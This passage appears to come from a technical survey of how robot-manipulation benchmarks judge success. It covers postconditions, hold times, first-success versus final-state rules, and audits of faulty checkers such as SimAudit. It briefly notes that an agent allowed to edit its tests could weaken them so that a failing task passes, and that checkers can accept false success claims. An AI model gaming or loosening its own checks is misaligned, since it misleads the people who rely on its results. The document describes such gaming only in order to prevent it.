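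In another of their tasks, an agent had to put a lid on. The lid ended up 6 mm off-centre and tilted by 5.6°, and the checker failed it because the limits were 2 mm and 4°. In the camera images, this result looked almost identical to a successful one, so an agent that relies on such images can't tell whether its success claim is true. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the task needs a 2 mm limit. A lid that has to seal may need it, but one that only keeps out dust probably doesn't.

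### Why a partial postcondition accepts partial success

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) studies a similar problem in ordinary software. An agent performs an action a, which changes the world from state s to state s′ and returns a response r. The paper calls a tool *atomic* if r always describes the change from s to s′ accurately. Real tools often aren't atomic. A request can take effect even though the reply is lost, or a server can report success after making only some of the changes.

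Their remedy is a postcondition Q(s′) that equals 1 only if the action has had all its intended effects. In one of their tasks, the agent has to update an invoice:

Q(s′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is right] ∧ [its amount is right].

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the server creates the row but leaves the amount blank, a checker that tests only whether the row exists returns success, even though the full postcondition fails.

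The same reasoning applies to any postcondition with several clauses, Q = q₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ … ∧ q_n. Removing a clause can only add to the states a checker accepts, and the added states are exactly those in which the robot did only part of the job. A checker that tests only whether the cup is above the board and the gripper has opened accepts a cup on its side, a cup in mid-air and a cup in jammed fingers. Adding a clause has the opposite risk, because the new clause can silently reject a good result.

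Writers can easily leave a clause out of a postcondition. In another task from Mansoor and colleagues, an agent must create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. Their printed postcondition tests the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so sending two messages would not violate it. They measure duplicate actions separately. They also point out that a system can't work out the postcondition from the tool call alone, so someone who knows the task has to write it.

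Their agents check the postcondition before they retry an action whose response was unclear. In simulated workflows with deliberate faults, this reduced duplicate actions while task success stayed about the same. The check seems even more useful for a robot. If a grasping skill times out after it has picked up the cup, calling it again will probably open the gripper and drop the cup.

A checker sometimes needs a third answer, "unknown", besides true and false. Treating "unknown" as a pass would have the same effect as deleting the condition being checked. Mansoor and colleagues use "unknown" when a change may not be visible yet. A simulator shows its current state immediately, but it may have no variable for the property being checked, such as whether a table is clean. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also record "unknown" when information is missing or the simulator doesn't support a check, and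 they leave the task pending until every required check passes.

### Making one skill's result fit the next skill

Hoare's logic also has a rule for running one program after another. Applied to two skills, it requires the postcondition of the earlier skill, Q₁, to imply the precondition of the later one, P₂:

Q₁ ⇒ P₂.

Every state that satisfies the earlier skill's postcondition must also satisfy the later skill's precondition. In the cup example, the grasp's postcondition guarantees that the robot holds the cup upright, as placing requires. It doesn't guarantee that the shelf is within reach, so the plan needs another step that moves the robot to the shelf. Mismatched thresholds can also break the rule. If the grasp contract allowed a tilt of 15° and the placing contract only 10°, a cup held at 12° would pass the first check and fail the second.

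Testing both conditions shows where a plan went wrong. If Q₁ is false, the grasp failed. If Q₁ is true and P₂ is false, either Q₁ doesn't guarantee P₂ or something changed between the two tests. If P₂ is true and the final test fails, the placement failed.

Rui and colleagues call the mismatch a *semantic handoff failure* and studied it in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark. When each trained skill started from a saved moment in a human demonstration, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 attempts, placed them on surfaces in 6 of 6 and reached a target location in 27 of 35. When the same skills started from wherever the previous one had left the robot, it completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plans. The two figures use different scoring methods and the samples are small, but the gap is large. It fits their explanation that the skills had learned from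 tidier starting positions than those they met in the second test.

The contracts in this study were sentences, which a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked against images from the robot's head and wrist cameras. Simulator state was used only to determine whether the whole task had succeeded. In the original version, the robot passed a navigation step once it had reached the target's area. Rui and colleagues then added an arm-reach clause, which required the target to appear close up and within reach of the arm. They ran the same ten tasks once under each rule, with the same starting scenes and skills.

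| Result over ten tasks | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 0 | 1 |
| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
| Failures to reach a position ready for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find or identify the target | 31 | 37 |
| Failures in grasping, placing or operating an object | 61 | 58 |

The solved task was to turn on a radio. The verifier rejected the robot's first approach because the head camera didn't show a radio close up, so the robot navigated again and got near enough to operate the switch. The other rows show that the stricter clause exposed more bad handoffs but barely improved the robot's skills, since failures in handling objects hardly changed. One success in a single set of runs is also weak evidence of improvement. Over three runs of the radio task, the robot completed 50% of the steps on average, with a standard deviation of 43 points.

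To check the verifier's failure verdicts, two of the researchers judged a sample of cases from the same camera views without seeing the verdicts. They could settle 21 cases, 20 of which were real failures. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of failure verdicts that are correct runs from about 76% to almost 100%.

Rui and colleagues' audit measured how many of the verifier's failure verdicts were wrong. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the verifier almost never rejects a skill that succeeded, which depends on the share of successes it rejected. If the robot had succeeded only twice in the cases they sampled, one wrong rejection would mean that the verifier had rejected half of the successes. The audit also didn't measure how often the verifier passed a failed skill, which is the error that sends a robot on to the next step too early.

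The arm-reach clause is the same whether the robot is about to grasp a cup or open a door. Rui and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a more general solution in which the verifier tests the current postcondition together with a readiness condition for the next skill. For example, the object would have to be visible and within reach before a grasp, and the robot would have to be holding the object, with the surface in reach, before a placement. With access to simulator state, a program could check most of these conditions directly, for instance by searching for a collision-free arm path.

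### Separating the behaviour from its test

If one person or agent writes both a skill and its test, the same mistake can end up in both. Suppose a programmer believes that opening the gripper above the shelf is enough to place a cup. The skill will open the gripper there, and the test will check only that the gripper is open above the shelf, so it will pass even if the cup falls on the floor.

Qin and colleagues' system turns written laboratory protocols into simulated tasks. One agent extracts the ordered steps and builds the scene. Another writes a robot program for these steps, while a third writes a success condition for each step, choosing from a library of tests on simulator state. The third agent never sees the program, so it has to derive the conditions from the protocol rather than from what the program does. The system accepts a task only if the program runs, the resulting states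 satisfy the conditions, and another agent, which looks at images of the run, finds that it matches the protocol.

In a trial with 100 task descriptions, 58 passed at the first attempt. Another 15 passed when the system reran the simulation, 8 after it automatically corrected the starting scene, and the last 19 after a person made corrections. These figures measure how much work it takes to make the program and the conditions agree, not how often the conditions are right. Both agents start from the same extracted steps, so if the system misreads "beaker" as "flask" when extracting them, the program and the test will both use the flask. The procedure is also better at finding conditions that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. A condition that is always true would never conflict with a working program, and the image review judges the run rather than the condition.

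In the system of Liu and colleagues, one agent watches a video of a real robot, builds a simulated scene, and writes both a program that solves the task and a checker. A separate agent then tests the checker on failed attempts, which the checker should reject, and on different valid ways of doing the task, which it should accept. The reviewing agent looks in particular for successes in which objects pass through each other, objects jump from place to place, or conditions are true only for a moment. If it finds a fault, the first agent revises the environment. Testing valid alternatives matters because a checker can easily end up accepting only the solution its author had in mind, such as placing the cup with the left hand.

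An evaluator can also compare the instruction with the checker to find requirements that the checker omits and tests that it adds, like the one that required two bottles at the centre of the table. This comparison doesn't settle every case, since people expect some things that an instruction doesn't state, such as an upright cup.

A test should stay fixed while an agent tries to pass it. When a generated task fails a check, Wang, Zhou and colleagues let their agent change the object or the kitchen layout within set bounds, but not the goal or the robot's limits. Otherwise the agent could make a failing task pass by weakening the test.

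In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a language-model agent reads the task and asks about anything that would change the result, such as how far a container may tilt. It then proposes when a job starts, when it is complete and what counts as failure. After a person confirms the proposal, a compiler that uses no language model turns it into code. Only tests on simulator state can decide success. If the task has a requirement that the system can't measure, the compiler stops instead of substituting an easier test.

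The developers then run three automatic checks on the code. A static check looks for invalid definitions. A reset check confirms that objects meet the starting conditions and continue to meet them for four seconds without robot control. An idle check runs the whole evaluation while the robot does nothing, and rejects it if any job is completed. In one trial, the developers widened the starting region for a conveyor task to cover the entire hall. The code passed the static and reset checks, but the idle run recorded four completed jobs. An idle run requires few resources and would suit almost any benchmark, since a robot that never moves shouldn't succeed.

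The developers acknowledge that these checks can't show whether a test matches the intent of the task. The code passed all three checks when they changed the permitted tilt from 10° to 45°, and again when they set it to 1°, because the simulation contains no information about which angle the person had in mind.

The developers also measured the problem on a task in which a robot moves a container from a pallet to a conveyor. Four language models each wrote three evaluations directly from the instruction, and the developers compared the results with 15 labelled recordings, 4 of successes and 11 of failures. At first, 6 of the 12 evaluations passed the automatic checks. After the models revised their work using feedback from the checks, all 12 passed, but they still gave 21 wrong verdicts on the recordings, the same number as before. One model's three evaluations rejected every successful recording,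 which accounts for 12 of the errors. In the other nine, evaluations counted failed recordings as successes.

When the models could ask questions first, every evaluation that ran agreed with all the labels. This was partly because the instruction hadn't said that the job was complete only when the container entered an X-ray machine further along the conveyor. Another language model, which had a private description of the intended task, answered the questions. A real person might answer less consistently, or approve a proposal without noticing a wrong angle.

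## Deciding when the verdict counts: first success, final state or a required hold

Suppose a robot sets a cup on a shelf and the cup passes every test in the placing contract, but two seconds later the robot's elbow knocks it to the floor. Whether this rollout counts as a success depends on the evaluation window, and the choice of window can affect which of two policies scores higher.

### How the rules relate

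Let g(s_t) equal 1 if all the success conditions hold in state s_t and 0 otherwise, in a rollout that runs from step 0 to step T. Then

success at any time: A = max over t of g(s_t),

success at the end: E = g(s_T),

held success: H = 1 if g(s_t) = 1 for h steps in a row, and 0 otherwise.

A rollout that succeeds at the end has also succeeded at some time, because the last step is one of the steps. Held success implies success at some time as well. But E and H don't imply each other. A cup may stand on the shelf for five seconds and then fall, or it may arrive there just as time runs out. Here are five rollouts of ten steps each, with h = 3:

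| What happened to the cup | g at each step | Any time | At the end | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the shelf | 0000011111 | yes | yes | yes |
| It stands there until the arm knocks it off | 0001111000 | yes | no | yes |
| It touches down and topples off at once | 0001000000 | yes | no | no |
| The robot puts it down as time runs out | 0000000001 | yes | yes | no |
| It never reaches the shelf | 0000000000 | no | no | no |

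A stricter rule requires g = 1 at each of the last h steps. Only the first rollout passes, and any rollout that passes this rule also passes the other three.

An early stop ends the rollout at the first step with g = 1. That step becomes the last one, so A = E for every rollout. The first four rollouts in the table would each leave a row of zeros followed by a single 1. Nobody could tell from these records which cups would have stayed on the shelf, and nobody could use them to test a hold of more than one step. The published success rate is therefore an upper limit on what the policy would have scored at the end of full rollouts with the same checker and time limit.

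### A comparison that the rule reverses

In *Keypose or Dense?*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of expressing a robot's actions. A *dense* policy predicts a target for the arm at every time step. A *keypose* policy predicts the pose that should end the current stage of the task, such as the grasping pose, and a simple controller moves the arm there at a limited speed. In their main task, StackCube, a simulated arm must place one cube on another. The policies learned from 100 demonstrations and had 200 steps, or 10 seconds, to finish.

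At the end of the rollout, the cube was correctly stacked in 71.2% of dense rollouts and 61.1% of keypose rollouts, so the dense policies look about ten points better. But the keypose policies had lost success after reaching it in 27.6% of their successful rollouts, compared with 10.3% for the dense policies. Call this share L. If a lost success stays lost, the success rates satisfy E = A × (1 − L), which gives

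keypose: A = 61.1 / (1 − 0.276) = 84.4%,

dense: A = 71.2 / (1 − 0.103) = 79.4%.

The published rates of success at any time are 83.6% for keypose and 79.7% for the other policy type, which confirms that keypose leads on this measure, by 3.9 points (95% interval 0.6 to 7.2). These rates differ slightly from the calculated values, probably because they average twelve training runs per policy type while the end-of-rollout figures average six. Keypose trails by 10.1 points when success is judged at the end of the rollout. A benchmark that stopped each rollout at the first success would have shown only keypose's 3.9-point lead.

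Keypose policies also succeed sooner, which gives them more time to undo the success. Their median first success came at step 70, leaving 130 steps, while the dense policies' came at step 102, leaving 98. This difference explains little of the gap. If the dense policies had kept losing successes at the same rate for another 32 steps, the share they lost would have risen from 10.3% to about 13%.

Ge and colleagues then trained both kinds of policy to stop. At each query the policy predicts its next 50 steps, and an added output marks which of them come after the end of the demonstrated task. When the predicted end falls within the next eight steps, the policy carries out the steps before that end and then sends no more commands, so the arm holds its last target. The policy has no access to the checker's verdict.

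| StackCube, success rate | Dense | Keypose |
|---|---|---|
| Any time, no learned stop | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| At the end, no learned stop | 71.2% | 61.1% |
| Any time, learned stop | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| At the end, learned stop | 77.4% | 77.2% |

With the learned stop, the share of successes later lost falls to about 9% for keypose and 3% for dense. This suggests that the robot's actions after stacking the cube caused most of the losses, since an unstable stack would have fallen even if the robot had stopped. Keypose no longer trails dense in the final state, although the interval for the remaining difference (−5.3 to +5.1 points) is too wide to establish that the two are equal.

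### The rules that evaluators use

Counting success at any time is common. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) train robots by trial and error with a reward from a model that watches video of the robot. They evaluate each policy by running it for a fixed number of steps and counting the rollout as a success if the true success condition holds at any step. They deliberately count even a brief lift of an object, as earlier work on this kind of training does. On their physical robot, success at any point also counts for touching a strawberry, lifting a can, and opening or closing a drawer. But for pushing a can towards a cube, they check whether the can ends up within 1 cm of the cube.

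The documentation of ManiSkill, the simulator that includes StackCube, tells evaluators to run every rollout to its time limit and record both "success_once" and "success_at_end". Its guide to learning from demonstrations says that success_once is generally the only metric that matters and the one researchers typically report. ManiSkill's reinforcement learning guide lists the same metrics without this advice. Ge and colleagues likewise used success at any time as their primary measure, and they found the reversal because they also recorded success at the end. The documentation of RLinf, a framework for training robot policies, lists success_once among the evaluation metrics in *Logs and Results* but no success rate for the final state.

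Some benchmarks still end a trial as soon as the task succeeds. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for both policies and agents, ends execution when the task is complete. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on simulated and physical robots, ends a simulated trial when a separate evaluator detects success. The model can ask to end the trial earlier, but the request takes effect only if the evaluator confirms success. On the physical robot, the model can end the trial by reporting completion, whether or not it is right. A model that stops too early therefore fails on hardware but may continue in simulation, where it can also infer from the refusal that the task isn't finished. This makes the two success rates harder to compare, even though the success criteria are the same.

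*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) shows how early such a verdict can come. All 173 successful rollouts that involved a high-level agent ended after the conditions had held for one step. One task was to store a block while leaving a drawer open. In a run without a verification step, the checker returned success while the block was falling at about 1.66 m/s. The simulator recorded 20 steps per second, so the block was moving about 8 cm between readings. The verdict didn't depend on where the block landed, though it may well have landed in the right place.

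### Matching the rule to the task

The instruction usually indicates whether a result has to last. For "Put the cup on the shelf", the cup must still be on the shelf after the robot has finished, whereas "Press the bell" only requires the press to happen.

| Task | Suitable rule | What another rule would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a shelf | Conditions true throughout the last second | Success at any time accepts a cup that falls off later |
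| Lift a cup and hold it | Conditions true for the required time without a break | Success at any time accepts a cup that slips out at once |
| Press a bell | Condition true at any time | Success at the end rejects a good press once the button has sprung back |
| Press a bell, then put a cup on a shelf | Press at any time, then the cup on the shelf throughout the last second | A test of both at the same moment may never pass |

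For the last task, the checker needs to remember the press:

S = 1[the bell was pressed at some step] × 1[the cup was on the shelf at each of the last h steps].

If the order matters, it must also store the time of the press and compare it with the time the robot placed the cup.

"Lift" can mean an event or a lasting state. A robot that raises a can 5 cm and drops it has lifted the can, but most people who ask for a can to be picked up want it to stay in the gripper. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps a benchmark's original test for "Lift Can", which reads the can's pose and doesn't require a stable hold in the air. Its score is therefore comparable with other results on the benchmark, but it doesn't show how well the agents can hold a can.

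A checker can miss a brief event that falls between two of its readings. At 20 readings per second, it may not notice a bell button that stays down for 30 milliseconds. The checker should read events at every physics step, which is usually much shorter than a control step, or have the simulator record the contact when it happens. Judges that watch video can also miss brief events. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed failures of their reward model and attributed 34% of them mainly to missed contacts and changes of state, which can occur between two queries of the model.

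For a state that should last, the evaluator must also choose the hold time. It should be long enough for a bad state to reveal itself. A falling cup leaves a height tolerance of 1 cm within about √(2 × 0.01 / 9.81) = 0.045 seconds, so even a short hold rejects it. Toppling starts more slowly. If a tall bottle of length ℓ behaves like a thin rod standing on its end, a small initial tilt θ₀ grows as

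θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(λt), where λ = √(3 × 9.81 / 2ℓ).

For a bottle 20 cm tall, λ is about 8.6 per second. A tilt of 1° reaches the contract's limit of 10° after 0.35 seconds, and a tilt of 0.01° reaches it after 0.9 seconds. A one-second hold, which Song and colleagues require in their repaired checkers, would catch both tilts. It would miss a ball that is 10 cm from the edge of a shelf and rolling towards it at 2 cm/s, because the ball needs five seconds to fall off.

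A speed limit would detect that the ball is still moving. For success in its trials on a physical robot, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) requires a placed object to rest in a stable configuration, free of the gripper. A simulator can test whether the object is nearly motionless, but this test alone could pass a bottle that has just begun to topple, because the bottle hardly moves at first. The hold and the speed test both take little computation, so an evaluator can use them together.

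Requiring a hold can greatly lower a success rate. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a study of how mirrors disrupt robot policies, includes a test that counts a 10 mm separation only if it lasts. In one group of arrangements, the VPP2 policy reached that distance in 8 of 15 rollouts and a WALL-OSS policy in 13 of 15, but neither achieved a sustained, valid separation. Counting success when a rollout first reached 10 mm would have raised the scores from zero to 53% and 87%, unless some of those rollouts broke another condition.

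A long hold can also cause silent failures near the time limit. If the robot has 10 seconds and puts the cup down correctly after 9.5, a one-second hold can't finish in time. The evaluator can avoid this by accepting a first success any time up to the limit and then watching for one more second.

### The case against watching for longer

There is a good argument for ending a rollout at the first success. Suppose a policy learned from demonstrations that all stop once the cup is on the shelf, so its training data show nothing after that moment. If the evaluator keeps the policy running, it must still produce commands, and these may send the arm back to the cup and knock it over. The policy would then score low because of the missing data, even if it is good at placing cups.

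Training data can affect what a policy does after it succeeds. *VREgo* (2026) trains robots on movements that people record with virtual-reality headsets. In one variant, the data still included the person's pause after letting go of an object, and the policy hovered after the release. Hovering is harmless, but a policy trained without any data from after the release could do something worse.

A longer time limit can only raise the share of rollouts that succeed at some point, but it also gives the robot more chances to undo a finished task. When Ge and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations with added pauses and detours, the dense policies succeeded at some point in 45.7% of rollouts within 200 steps and 71.1% within 400. The keypose policies' rate rose from 84.7% to 88.8%. If only the final state counts, fast policies also have to leave the result undisturbed for longer than slow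 ones. Stopping at the first success also saves computing time. The successful keypose rollouts took a median of 70 steps to succeed, so stopping them there instead of at the 200-step limit would avoid roughly half of all simulated steps.

These are reasons to measure success at any time, but they don't justify discarding the rest of the rollout. A timer, a person, a separate detector or the policy itself has to stop a physical robot, because it has no simulator checker to switch it off at the right moment. A cup that ends up on the floor is no use to the owner, even if it was briefly on the shelf. The evaluator should therefore test the policy together with whatever will stop it in use. If another program will take over once a detector reports that the cup is in place, the simulated rollout should end on that detector's signal too, and the checker should only record whether the signal came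 at the right time.

A language-model agent has to decide when to finish, and in RUIBench reaching the goal doesn't end the episode. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates the state an agent leaves behind from whether it closes the task correctly. In one test, each trajectory was kept fixed and every final report was changed to "success". This raised the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B by 10.0 and 11.7 points, because these models had often completed a task without closing it. Scores fell for most of the other models tested this way. A single score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that failed to complete the task from one that completed it but failed to close it.

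### Stopping late or stopping too soon

Robotics researchers were already measuring the drawbacks of stopping rules before the recent language-model benchmarks. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied assembly tasks such as pushing a peg into a socket, fitting a gear and threading a nut. It noted that earlier systems trained in simulation and then run on a physical robot usually worked for a fixed time, which creates a trade-off between finishing more tasks and wasting less time.

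Suppose five rollouts first succeed after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 seconds, and all remain successful afterward. Stopping them all at 6 seconds gives four successes, with an average delay of 1.5 seconds between success and stopping. Stopping at 12 seconds gives five successes, but the average delay rises to 6 seconds because the first four keep running until the slowest one succeeds.

Noseworthy and colleagues instead trained the policy to predict its own success. At each step t it outputs a number a_t between 0 and 1, and during training it receives the penalty

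R_t = −|a_t − y_t|,

where y_t is 1 if the simulator state shows success and 0 otherwise. In use, the robot stops once a_t exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold stops it sooner but increases the risk of stopping before the task is done. The researchers varied the threshold in simulation and compared the results with those for different fixed times. For the same success rate, the predicted stop led to shorter delays, especially at high success rates.

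They then ran 45 trials per task on a physical robot. The last column of the table comes from their version of IndustReal, an earlier method that runs for a fixed time.

| Task | Success rate | Stops that followed a real success | Successes that led to a stop | Delay, predicted stop | Delay, fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 84% | 100% | 100% | 2.2 s | 6.6 s |
| Gear | 98% | 95% | 100% | 3.2 s | 6.6 s |
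| Nut | 69% | 74% | 74% | 6.5 s | 7.7 s |

The two methods also use different policies, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference in delay. In the nut task, a properly threaded nut sits only a fraction of a millimetre lower than a loose one, and about a quarter of the stops based on predicted success were in effect false success claims, because the task had failed. Without force readings, the share of correct stops in the peg task fell from 100% to 59%.

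FORGE is also relevant to the complaint about missing data. During training, every episode ran for its full length, even after the robot had succeeded, so the policy also learned from the time after success. Developers who train policies on demonstrations can do something similar by recording a few more seconds of the arm withdrawing and staying still.

A policy's own stop signal can also use a hold. *SEES* (2026) adds an output that predicts after each action whether the current subtask is finished. A counter tracks these predictions and resets whenever the predicted probability drops below a threshold. This makes one mistaken prediction less likely to end the subtask, but each extra step of waiting adds delay.

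### What to log and report

The most useful approach is to run each rollout without an early stop, record g at every step and apply the rules afterwards. The record should also include the separate clauses of the success condition and the time of any success claim or stop command. Isaac Sim's *Metrics Design* documents software that supports this, with one component that records data during the simulation, for example after each step, and another that computes the metric from the recording. For a task with several parts, *X2Real* (2026) logs when each part is first completed, any failure events and final success. If the robot opened a drawer and then pushed it shut, the log would include the completion even though the final state failed.

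Evaluators should choose the main rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their policy. They should publish the time limit with it. Ge and colleagues set their limit at 200 steps by multiplying the length of the longest of 100 demonstrations (127 steps) by 1.5 and rounding up to the next multiple of 50.

A results table for a placing task could report the share of rollouts that succeeded at any time, the share that met the success condition throughout the last second, and the share of successful rollouts that later stopped meeting it. If computing time is limited, the evaluator can end each rollout a fixed time after first success, such as three seconds. This gives fast and slow policies the same amount of time to undo their success, but it misses anything that happens later.

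When a success doesn't last, the evaluator can find out why by saving the simulator's complete state at the first success and continuing from it twice, once with the policy still running and once with the arm held still. If a placed cup falls both times, the robot probably left it in an unstable position. If it falls only when the policy keeps running, the placement was sound and the robot needs a better way to stop.

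## Testing the success checker before trusting it

A hold time doesn't fix a checker that tests the wrong conditions. If the checker accepts a cup lying on its side, a one-second hold only confirms that the cup lay there for a second. The evaluator also has to test the checker on scenes where a person already knows whether the robot fulfilled the instruction.

### What an expert demonstration leaves untested

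Developers can test a checker with a scripted expert, a program that reads the objects' exact positions and performs the task. RoboTwin 2.0 runs a scripted expert on every scene before a policy attempts it, and skips the scene if the checker rejects the expert's result.

This test says little about how often a checker is wrong. Its two error rates are

phantom-success rate = P(verdict is success | outcome is failure),

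silent-failure rate = P(verdict is failure | outcome is success),

where the bar means "given that". A proper demonstration always ends in a successful outcome, so it gives no information about phantom successes. Code that always returned "success" would pass the test. A demonstration gives some information about silent failures, but only along the expert's own route. If the expert always uses its right hand to put the cup in the middle of the shelf, a checker that wrongly requires the right hand or the middle will accept every demonstration.

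RoboTwin's filter can also hide faults. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,060 scored rollouts and 968 skipped scenes from running one policy on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The benchmark skipped 272 scenes to obtain 40 scored rollouts of putting an object in a cabinet. Some of these scenes may have been too hard for the script, but a fault in the checker or the physics would also have caused the benchmark to skip them.

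### Staging the scenes that demonstrations miss

Song and colleagues built SimAudit to find checker errors that occur outside the expert's trajectory. A language-model agent works out where a checker does not match its instruction, then sets up that scene in the simulator. Their example of the computer mouse held above its stand went through four stages: read, guess, stage and review.

In the reading stage, the agent receives the instruction, the checker's source code with every helper function it calls, and the code that decides when a rollout ends. It first writes down what must be true for the task to count as done, using only the instruction. Then it writes down what the checker accepts, using only the code. This order makes the code less likely to influence how the agent interprets the task. Here the instruction asks for an object on a stand, but the code tests only the horizontal distance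 and the two gripper commands.

Next, the agent proposes up to four scenes that the checker might misjudge. For each, it predicts the checker's verdict, states how a person would judge the scene, and names the line of code responsible. For the stand, it proposed scenes in which the robot holds the object above the stand, has sent the "open" command but not yet moved its fingers, sets the object down off-centre, or pushes the stand along with the object.

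The agent stages each scene by writing a short program that runs in the unmodified simulator and uses the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. In the mouse test, the checker's verdict switched from failure to success right after the "open" command, while the mouse was still 21 cm above the stand.

The agent could have built a scene that doesn't show what the agent claims, so SimAudit reruns the program with cameras around the objects. A vision-language model that didn't write the program reviews the images. It is given the instruction and the checker's verdict but not the code. Song and colleagues count a defect only if the images clearly show the disagreement and a robot could produce the scene. They exclude scenes where objects float without support or pass through each other.

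Over 142 tasks, the agent proposed 568 scenes, and the checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After review, 61 distinct defects remained in 49 tasks, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. RoboTwin shows why the review is necessary, since only 31 of its 91 scenes with the predicted verdict passed it. A robot couldn't reach 37 of the 91. In another 19, the images contradicted the agent's claim or showed a reasonable success. Three more didn't show the intended scene, and one repeated a known defect.

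Two people independently examined the 61 defects and confirmed them all. They also found no real defects among 50 randomly chosen candidates that the review had rejected. If 6% of the rejected candidates had been real defects, a sample of 50 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the review probably discarded few real defects. These checks don't measure how many defects SimAudit missed. The agent could propose only four scenes per task, so a task without a reported defect may still have one that those scenes didn't expose. An audit took an average of 18 minutes and $0.78 in model calls per task, or about 43 hours and $111 for all 142 tasks.

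### Three benchmarks that err in different directions

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 10 | 7 | 0 | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it |
| Unstated requirement | 5 | 1 | 9 | The digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same |
| Proxy signal | 15 | 0 | 1 | An "open" command counts as a released object |
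| Loose geometry | 0 | 8 | 2 | A straw lying across the rim counts as being in the cup |
| Transient success | 1 | 2 | 0 | A stack counts while it is toppling |
| **Phantom successes** | 20 | 17 | 3 | |
| **Silent failures** | 11 | 1 | 9 | |

Most causes make a checker err in only one direction. Unstated requirements make it too strict, while missing conditions, loose geometry and early verdicts make it too lenient. A proxy signal, which is an indirect reading used in place of the physical fact, can do either. For example, RoboTwin's checkers treat the gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8 and as closed if it was below 0.2. In one staged scene, the cup stands on its coaster and the arm has left, but the checker still reports failure because the last command was 0.7. The mouse above its stand is an example of the opposite error, a false success.

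Many of RoboCasa365's defects come from helper functions that several tasks share. These functions test contact and horizontal distance, so the checker counts fruit beside an overturned colander as being in the colander. Repairing one helper can correct many tasks. RoboDojo mostly has the opposite problem, counting successes as failures. Subtracting a few points from every simulated success rate to correct for inflation would therefore make RoboDojo's scores less accurate.

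In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker returned success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let these ten tests continue with the "open" command in place, every object ended up where it belonged. Such a phantom success may look harmless if the policy goes on to release the object, since the policy was only marked successful too early. But the checker also passes a policy that stops with the object in its gripper, and if the test ends as soon as the checker returns success, the record is the same for both policies.

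### Repairing a checker and testing the repair

Song and colleagues make the repairs in the same order as the checker's steps. They first replace indirect readings with physical ones, such as finger force instead of the gripper command. They then match the conditions to the instruction by adding those it requires and removing those it doesn't mention. Finally, they add the one-second hold.

The repaired checkers accept 1,233 rollouts by the scripted experts, which shows that the repairs haven't made the experts' routes fail. Developers rerun the scenes that revealed the 61 defects as regression tests after each change, to check that no old error has returned. But both tests use routes and defects the researchers already knew about, so a new condition could still reject a valid way of doing the task that neither the expert nor the agent tried.

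### How the repairs change published scores

A defect affects a score only if policies reach the scene that exposes it. Song and colleagues therefore ran released policies and scored each rollout with both the original and the repaired checker. One row shows how the two errors partly cancel. On RoboTwin, the original checkers gave π0.5 a success rate of 46.2%. The repaired checkers reversed 10.2% of its successes and 1.6% of its failures:

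successes lost: 46.2 × 0.102 = 4.7 points,

successes gained: (100 − 46.2) × 0.016 = 0.9 points,

new rate: 46.2 − 4.7 + 0.9 = 42.4%.

The published rate is 42.3%; the difference is due to rounding. The policy lost 50 successes and gained 9, so 5.6% of the verdicts changed but the score fell by only 3.9 points. If the losses and gains had been equal, the score wouldn't have changed, and comparing the totals wouldn't have revealed the errors.

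These figures are biased in the policies' favour because the rollouts continued after the original checker returned success, and the repaired checker could accept a later state. A policy that sent the "open" command early and then released the object properly still counted as successful.

VPP, a policy tested on RoboDojo, had the largest share of changed verdicts, at 10 of 110 rollouts (9.1%), and its success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. Song and colleagues tested policies on RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 only in tasks where they had found a defect, so the results for these two exaggerate how many verdicts would change across the full benchmarks. On RoboTwin, where they used all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed.

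Success rates on single tasks changed much more. On "click bell", the repaired checker lowered X-VLA's success rate from 95% to 20%, because the gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it. π0.5 lost all its successes on this task, while the LingBot-VA policy kept all of its. On "move stapler pad", the original checker had accepted none of the Evo-1 policy's rollouts, but the repaired one accepted most of them. The original had rejected staplers that lay on the pad but were a few degrees off a required angle that wasn't in the instruction.

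The repairs didn't change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, but this is only modestly reassuring. On RoboDojo, Rex-M1 scored 40.0% and VPP scored 39.1% with the repaired checkers, a difference of one rollout.

The number of defects also doesn't show which ones matter most. Across the five RoboTwin policies, the repaired checkers rejected 175 rollouts that the originals had accepted. In 92 of these, the robot never touched the button or stapler it was supposed to press. The simulator had reported contact points across air gaps of up to 2 cm, so a contact test needs to require a force. Another 50 of the 175 were successes that didn't last, although transient success was the main cause of only one of the benchmark's 31 defects. Only 15 of the 175 came from reading the gripper command during a grasp.

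### When a correction reverses the ranking

Small errors in the success checker matter more when the policies being compared are nearly equal. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks by hand in *Faster and Better?* after noticing that some accelerated policies scored higher than the originals. The accelerated versions save time by approximating part of the original policy's computation, so there is no obvious reason for them to handle objects better.

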